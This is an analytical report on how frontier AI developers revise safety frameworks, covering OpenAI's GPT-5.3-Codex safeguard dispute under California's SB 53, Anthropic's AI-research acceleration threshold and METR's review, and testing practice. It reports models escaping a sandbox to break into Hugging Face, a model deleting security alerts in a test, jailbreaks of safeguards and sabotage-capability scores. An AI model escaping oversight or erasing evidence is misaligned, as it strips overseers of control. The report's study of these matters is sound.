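Google DeepMind added a danger threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company extended biosecurity to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced the separate autonomy level with an approach to deceptive AI systems. The manipulation level, added in September 2025, covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The same version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research.

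This change clearly widens what counts as dangerous, which shows that commercial pressure doesn't decide every revision. It also makes it harder to argue that persuasion is too vague for a threshold, since a direct competitor wrote one. But a new threshold places few demands on a developer while its models remain far below it, so Google's commitment won't really be tested until a Gemini model gets close.

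### How far the frameworks remain from precise limits

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or named the level of model ability at which it would stop development.

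These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they may not match how the companies behave. They also reflect the standards of industries such as nuclear power, which have decades of accident data. They are useful here because they show how much room the texts leave. Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, for example, but Anthropic's includes the condition that the weapon has "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and OpenAI's does not contain those words. A model could therefore meet one company's threshold and not the other's.

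The table covers the changes that matter most for the sensitive category.

| Framework and date | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3 | These abilities do not need ASL-3 | Shrank |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A case for safety replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests miss risks or are too cautious | Blurred |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Clarifies what needs more than ASL-3 | Enlarged |
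| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Insider theft adds little to the risk | Same models, weaker safeguard |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Strongest safeguards become advice to the industry | One company cannot achieve them alone | Same models, weaker promise |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological weapons removed | None given | Shrank |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New-weapons threshold requires replacing experts, at a lower level of harm | Closer fit to the threat | Mixed |
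| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Other policies handle it | Shrank |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five criteria for tracking a risk | Focus on the risks that matter most | Shrank |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change after a rival's release | The risks may have changed | Same models, conditional safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Misuse could cause severe harm | Enlarged |

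## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over when safeguards were required

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long computing tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Within a week a watchdog group accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the rating required. Both sides accepted the rating but disagreed about whether it required those safeguards.

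### What a High rating requires

Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In OpenAI's table of risks and safeguards for such models, the safeguards column lists security controls against theft, protections against misuse, and protections against misalignment.

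Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from using the model to attack others. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and giving access only to trusted customers. OpenAI requires them "for external deployment", meaning release outside the company.

Misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI requires them "for large-scale internal deployment", since a model skilled at hacking could attack the company's own systems from inside. Cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating carries this requirement. To meet it, OpenAI must address every plausible route to severe harm with at least one of five claims: the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, it has sound values, it reliably follows instructions, overseers would catch and stop harmful actions, or its restricted access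 prevents it from causing the harm.

The disputed phrase, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. It begins a passage about models that could get past monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

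### OpenAI applies the rating as a precaution

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests on hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and simulated attacks on a network. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass all three. It succeeded in 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

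OpenAI considered these passes necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target. The model also failed every challenge in a harder test by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI could have cited the tests' limits and the model's failures to justify a lower rating, but it chose High because it could not rule the ability out.

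That choice had a commercial cost. OpenAI diverted some high-risk requests to a weaker model and made users who often sent such requests verify their identity. Its monitor raised many false alarms. On a deliberately hard set of examples, only 37% of the user prompts it flagged were high-risk or harmful. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a general-purpose jailbreak for the protections. OpenAI still deserves credit for accepting the label, though, like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it did so after months of work on the safeguards, when it had already borne much of the cost.

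The misalignment safeguards were less advanced. OpenAI had monitored its internal models for five months, but it reviewed their actions afterwards and could not use the monitoring to stop them. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which must show that its protections are sufficient. If the rating did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would have had to meet the standard another way or hold back large-scale internal use.

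### The complaint and the reply

The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

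OpenAI had anticipated part of this in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber rating required safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied publicly that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

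The Midas Project treated High cyber ability as enough to trigger a review, while OpenAI treated it as one of two required conditions. Adding a second condition makes the sensitive category smaller, even if the text stays the same.

### How much OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

OpenAI relied on proxy tests, such as the benchmark TerminalBench, and on the judgement of its own experts. These included the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints. The company conceded that it had neither robust tests for long-range autonomy nor a settled threshold. Without a settled threshold, no score could have clearly shown that the model had crossed it.

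The system card's other evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular's testers often had to restart the model because it gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and it failed the hardest scenarios for evading defences. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of the company's demanding definition of long-range autonomy, which requires a model to be able to complete a whole attack alone and deceive people where necessary.

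OpenAI also reported that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, likewise found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. But in Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that gains like this may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that kind.

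OpenAI's position is weakest in its inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed the model lacked autonomy, which it could not reliably measure either. OpenAI had already built the safeguards required by the first assumption, while the second excused it from safeguards it had not finished. A company trying to avoid the cost of oversight would make these choices, but so might one that sincerely believed the model was not very autonomous.

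### Testing the two readings

The framework's wording mostly supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column contains conditions such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response whenever such a model is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity row would add very little to that entry if it also applied only to autonomous models.

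The framework also lets OpenAI satisfy the misalignment requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy. The evidence it lists for this is tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement without new protections if it had convincing tests of autonomy, but it admitted that it did not.

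OpenAI's reading also has some support. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk listed beside it, and the only listed risk from a misbehaving model is the one that mentions autonomy. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted the ambiguity before the dispute. It concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards but that they might also depend on long-range autonomy.

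The requirement's purpose fits either reading. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is much less likely to defeat a company's monitoring than one that can persist for days, so it makes sense for autonomy to matter. But the requirement protects the systems OpenAI uses to detect every other danger, and waiting for proof of autonomy is risky when nobody can measure it well. On balance, the better reading is that a High cyber rating triggers the requirement and that good evidence of weak autonomy can satisfy it.

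OpenAI had time to settle the question, since it had predicted in a November 2025 report on an earlier coding model that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It then published its interpretation alongside the first model to which the disputed sentence applied, when a narrow reading benefited it most.

### Why the wording mattered in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, so the dispute concerned a possible violation of the law rather than only a voluntary promise. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on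 how serious the violations were and how long they lasted. The Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The law largely lets companies decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the requirement as a low floor, since a developer can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it communicates honestly about the plan and doesn't violate it. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have avoided the alleged violation by adding the safeguards or by amending the sentence that required them before the release. Amending the sentence would have been far easier, but it would have shown the public that OpenAI was narrowing its own requirement.

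### Enforceable promises and vague drafting

Before SB 53, a company gained goodwill by making a broad promise and risked only embarrassment by breaking it. Now breaking that promise can also lead to an investigation, a lawsuit and a fine. A promise to take "appropriate" measures carries much less risk, because an opponent must first prove what was appropriate. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise less.

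The size of the penalty makes the second effect more likely. SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Few companies would delay a leading model to avoid that fine. But removing a precise sentence from a policy takes almost no effort, so even a small legal risk can persuade a company's lawyers to do it.

OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its official framework under the California law. According to OpenAI's announcement, the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go "beyond current legal requirements". The two documents describe dangerous cyber ability in nearly the same words but attach different consequences to it.

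| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets | High | Tier 2 |
| Safeguards at that level | Security controls, misuse safeguards and misalignment safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations that bring risk to "acceptable levels" |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
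| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

If the new document had been OpenAI's legal framework in February, the Midas Project could not have pointed to a specific missing safeguard, because the document doesn't tie specific safeguards to any tier. It would have had to show that OpenAI's measures were inappropriate or that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI makes the initial judgment on both. OpenAI also describes most of the document's loss-of-control tiers, which cover models that deceive people or escape oversight, as "exploratory".

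The legal document is stronger in other ways. It covers much smaller disasters, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. OpenAI must also publish material changes to the document, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. A change like February's would therefore be made public, though possibly after the release of the model it affects.

This pattern fits the drafting incentive, but one document can't prove the motive. OpenAI gives an ordinary explanation for having two frameworks: the laws use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and the company wants to keep developing its internal policy. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, before the law took effect. California can still limit how vague the frameworks can be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists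 how detailed they should be among the choices the state faces.

OpenAI has also asked for stricter rules. In August 2026, it urged California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It was already paying for such measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A statutory requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors, and no company could avoid it by writing a vaguer framework. The head of one AI company warned that the requirement could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals.

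### After the Hugging Face attack

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026), Johnston recalled OpenAI's February defence and argued that these models "clearly" had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should now apply under either reading. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

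The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, since newer models carried it out. It also happened during a hacking test, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test, so one could dispute whether this counts as "large-scale internal deployment". But the models escaped a sandbox and moved through OpenAI's research network, which is very close to the danger described in the disputed passage. The missing autonomy tests became an urgent problem within five months.

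As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised, and California has announced no finding on the February complaint. The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 for each violation of its general unfair competition law, plus any profits from the alleged conduct. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every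 major AI lab has identified.

If the state wins its claim that OpenAI misled people, companies will get less protection than they might hope from moving precise promises out of the legal framework, because any public assurance about safety could lead to a lawsuit. Vague wording might not help much either, since a general assurance that testing is safe can mislead people as easily as a detailed one.

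## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled, so disagreement about it has mostly concerned measurement, whereas OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what a sentence meant. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. An outside evaluator with access to the confidential version of that report calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met.

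### A warning of a feedback loop

This threshold concerns what a model does for the company that built it, while most capability thresholds concern what a customer or a thief could do with a model. If AI makes a developer's researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and does research better, so the model after that comes sooner too. Other dangerous abilities may then also arrive early, leaving less time to build tests and safeguards. Zinner also quotes a worry from Anthropic's stock-market filings that the company's staff may lose the ability to follow and control parts of the work as Claude does more of it.

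Anthropic first set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in version 2 of its policy, and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, according to Anthropic's log of changes, was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) quantified this as two years of growth, at the average rate of early 2018 to early 2024, happening in one year. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the upper level required growth of more than 1,000-fold in one year.

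Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the doubling as two years of 2018–2024 progress compressed into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that overall AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant overall capabilities.

The two readings are far apart, as a simple model in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) implies. In the model, progress depends on computing power for training and on better methods, which researchers find by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the rate of discovery. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take two to three times the usual rate of discovery, and so four to nine times the labour. On similar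 assumptions, doubling the labour would speed up discovery about 1.4 times and overall progress by only 20 to 30%. If Anthropic had chosen productivity, it would have reached the threshold much earlier. But version 2.1 already measured overall progress, so the April change looks like a clarification, as Anthropic called it.

The other part of the threshold changed more. According to Zinner, a model can meet the version 3.4 threshold either through the doubling or by being able to do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff for a comparable price. Replacing that staff is much harder than replacing a beginner, so a model could have crossed the old lower level without meeting either current test. The sabotage threshold that Anthropic added in version 3.0 may bring some of those models back into the sensitive category, since it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily.

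### How the baseline decides the result

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, defines the doubling as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. Either a forecast or an observation can satisfy the definition.

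Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 15 points in a year on some index of ability. If they gained an average of 7.5 points a year before AI began to help, the company is moving at 2.0 times that baseline and has reached the threshold. If the company instead uses its best sustained period before then as the baseline, when its models gained 9 points a year, the same 15 points is 1.67 times the baseline, and the company would need 18 points in a year to reach the threshold.

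A good argument for using the fastest earlier pace is that if ordinary causes once produced 9 points a year, they could do so again, and a comparison with the average would partly credit AI with a lucky run. But the fastest pace can never be lower than the average over the same period, so this baseline makes the threshold harder to reach than an average would, and version 2.1 used an average. Anthropic's public notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention a clearer definition but don't discuss the choice of baseline, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the change was a correction.

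### What reaching the threshold costs

Before version 3, if a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model with its own goals and explained how it had reduced them. If a model reached the upper level, Anthropic had to meet at least the ASL-4 security standard, which had to protect the model's weights from theft by states. A developer could spend years trying to meet that standard, and its researchers would work more slowly under it.

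Zinner describes the company plans that reaching the threshold now triggers. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' goals, partly by examining their internal workings. It aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its established bug bounty programs combined. It plans to describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

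These plans would take money and staff time, and constant recording could slow the research that Anthropic most wants to speed up. But none of them requires the company to stop training or withhold a model. Finding that the threshold has been met would therefore burden Anthropic much less than it would have in 2025, though still more than finding that it hasn't.

### The February report and the staff survey

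On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May 2025 a similar difficulty over biological weapons had led it to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, but this time it kept the less burdensome label. It did publish a report on the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That report covers some of the same ground as the affirmative case, so the public lost less information from the lower label than it might have.

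Later that month, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence came from a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

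The survey was the weakest part. METR thought it revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was unsuitable. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that matters slightly in a small survey and that favoured the conclusion the company wanted. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had considered full automation but had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could fully automate it.

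METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. Anthropic agreed to revise the report, and METR published one review of the original and another of the expected changes. METR also recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers, along with measures that would reveal an acceleration earlier.

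### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to be very informative.

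With the tests exhausted, the determination relied more on estimates of the pace of progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators, the measures that should show a change first, pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the faster progress of 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason it was continuing.

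The confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

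"Less than a factor of 2" could mean 1.97 or 1.2, and a reader would react very differently to those numbers. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. Anthropic could have published a range, or repeated the sentence about exceeding two, without revealing how it trains its models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July but that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. These judgements are compatible because METR understands the threshold as an early warning, intended to be reached while the danger is still small. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it in July.

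### METR's estimate for October

METR also studied what had happened since July. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

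METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares this with other estimates, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collected from the system cards.

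| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Below 2 |
| One indicator from the confidential version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a later Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
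| METR, using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, judgement from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent unreleased models. They are stronger evidence of a lasting change in Anthropic's pace than the released models alone, which could also fit one unusually large advance followed by a return to the normal pace. Nobody outside the company could have known about the unreleased models without this kind of access.

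The low figure of 1.4 shows the baseline problem in real data. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the baseline too low and the acceleration look too large, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate any later increase.

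It is even harder to say how much of the increase comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but one researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus. Another researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls measure the productivity that version 3.1 had excluded from the definition, and a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for a training run.

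### What the redactions removed

Readers can't properly check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts of future models' performance and, Cotra notes, METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. That judgement decides whether the second half of the definition is satisfied. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and mark where a redaction mattered, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its word much more than it would like.

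Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress would do harm if competitors could use the evidence behind it to speed up. But the details are also valuable trade secrets, so withholding them benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were made for public safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

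### The filings of October and November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. US law requires a company doing this to file a prospectus that describes its business and risks. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet placed any current model above that threshold.

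The November amendment also dealt with control over the research. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic had no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

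METR published its two reports on 5 November. On 9 November Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. The next day, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, who quotes the announcement, Anthropic relied on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on what it had observed in its existing models.

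The system card and the filing are consistent because the card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's progress across models, including future ones. The definition allows for this, which is sensible because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for clear benchmark evidence would always act late.

But a forecast is harder for others to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had already redacted the relevant forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the decision. The company said it was still assessing the data and considering the implications.

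The determination is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted against its own interests than it first appears. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's filing presented AI that improves AI as its core business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. Investors may therefore take "dramatically accelerated progress" as good news, whereas they would not buy shares because a model might help make weapons. Buyers of shares can also sue over important risks that a prospectus leaves out, which gives the company another reason to disclose them. Both considerations made the burdensome label more attractive in November than it had been in August.

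### Rounding, uncertainty or a working check

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic chose its August wording for convenience. Every simplification that METR identified in the public text made the acceleration look smaller, and the February survey contained an error in the same direction. But Anthropic gave METR the confidential version and let it publish the 1.97, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the number. It also told METR in private that its central estimate was probably too high. If Anthropic believed that, "less than a factor of 2" was its honest best guess, stated with more confidence than it had.

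It was unclear whether the threshold had been crossed in July. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold, as do most of its other ranges, and researchers with access to the confidential data mostly leaned towards "not crossed". That uncertainty left open which label to apply, and Anthropic had chosen the cautious one for Claude Opus 4. The definition also counts expected acceleration, so a company that measures 1.97 in July, with better models in training, has some reason to expect two soon, even if it doubts it has reached two yet. On that reading, Anthropic could have made its November determination in August.

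Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, goes further for the later period. She compares METR's October findings with the text of version 3.4 and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason it stayed so fast. She also finds the staff's estimate of a twelvefold speed-up surprisingly close to her own calculation, which suggests about tenfold once easy discoveries start to run out.

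Cotra's conclusion is plausible, but it relies on a different baseline from the policy's. METR compared the latest year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, requires twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 20% faster than that average, a measured speedup of 2.0 would fall to 1.67. METR's comparison could also understate the speedup, because AI was already helping somewhat in 2025 and the pace without it would have been slower. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic was near the threshold in July and probably at or past it by October.

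Outside scrutiny clearly improved the record. METR caught the miscounted survey answer in the first report, and without METR the public would know neither the 1.97 figure nor the result from unreleased models. It is less certain whether the scrutiny changed Anthropic's decision. Three days before METR published, the company wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, but METR's staff had already been asking questions inside the company for weeks.

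The scrutiny also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not. Heavy redactions make an outside review compulsory only for a model past this threshold, so Anthropic's decision that no model had passed it also meant that no outside review was compulsory.

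The review that did take place appeared twelve weeks after the public report and sixteen weeks after the July date it assessed. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it previously would have in thirty-two.

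## Which models and training runs are tested and monitored

METR could estimate Anthropic's pace partly because the company showed it scores for unreleased models. Outsiders rarely get such access, so the developer usually decides alone which models anyone examines and how closely. A developer can find fewer dangerous models without changing the wording of a capability threshold, by testing fewer models or testing each one less thoroughly.

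### What cheaper testing saves and misses

To decide what to evaluate, a company first has to decide which models count as new or as frontier models. A company that tests only its flagship avoids a round of tests for every smaller, updated or specialised version, but it may miss a version with one dangerous skill. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, raised this worry in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). He noted that a model fine-tuned for cybersecurity, for example, can behave very differently from the original.

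The company also decides whether use by its own staff counts as deployment. If only public release counts, engineers can start working with a new model at once and leave the tests for later. But a model with access to the company's systems can do damage there before it is released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so a research model that OpenAI never plans to release can get little attention unless someone suspects that it is Critical.

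Testing half as often costs about half as much, but models can improve more between tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models' ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months. It grows by a factor of 1.7 between tests three months apart and by a factor of 2.8 between tests six months apart, so a company that tests every six months needs a wider safety margin. The gap between tests also matters within one long training run, because a model may gain a dangerous ability halfway through and use it before anyone tests the finished version.

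The effort put into each test matters as much as how often models are tested. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Stopping after one attempt saves computing power and staff time, but an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying.

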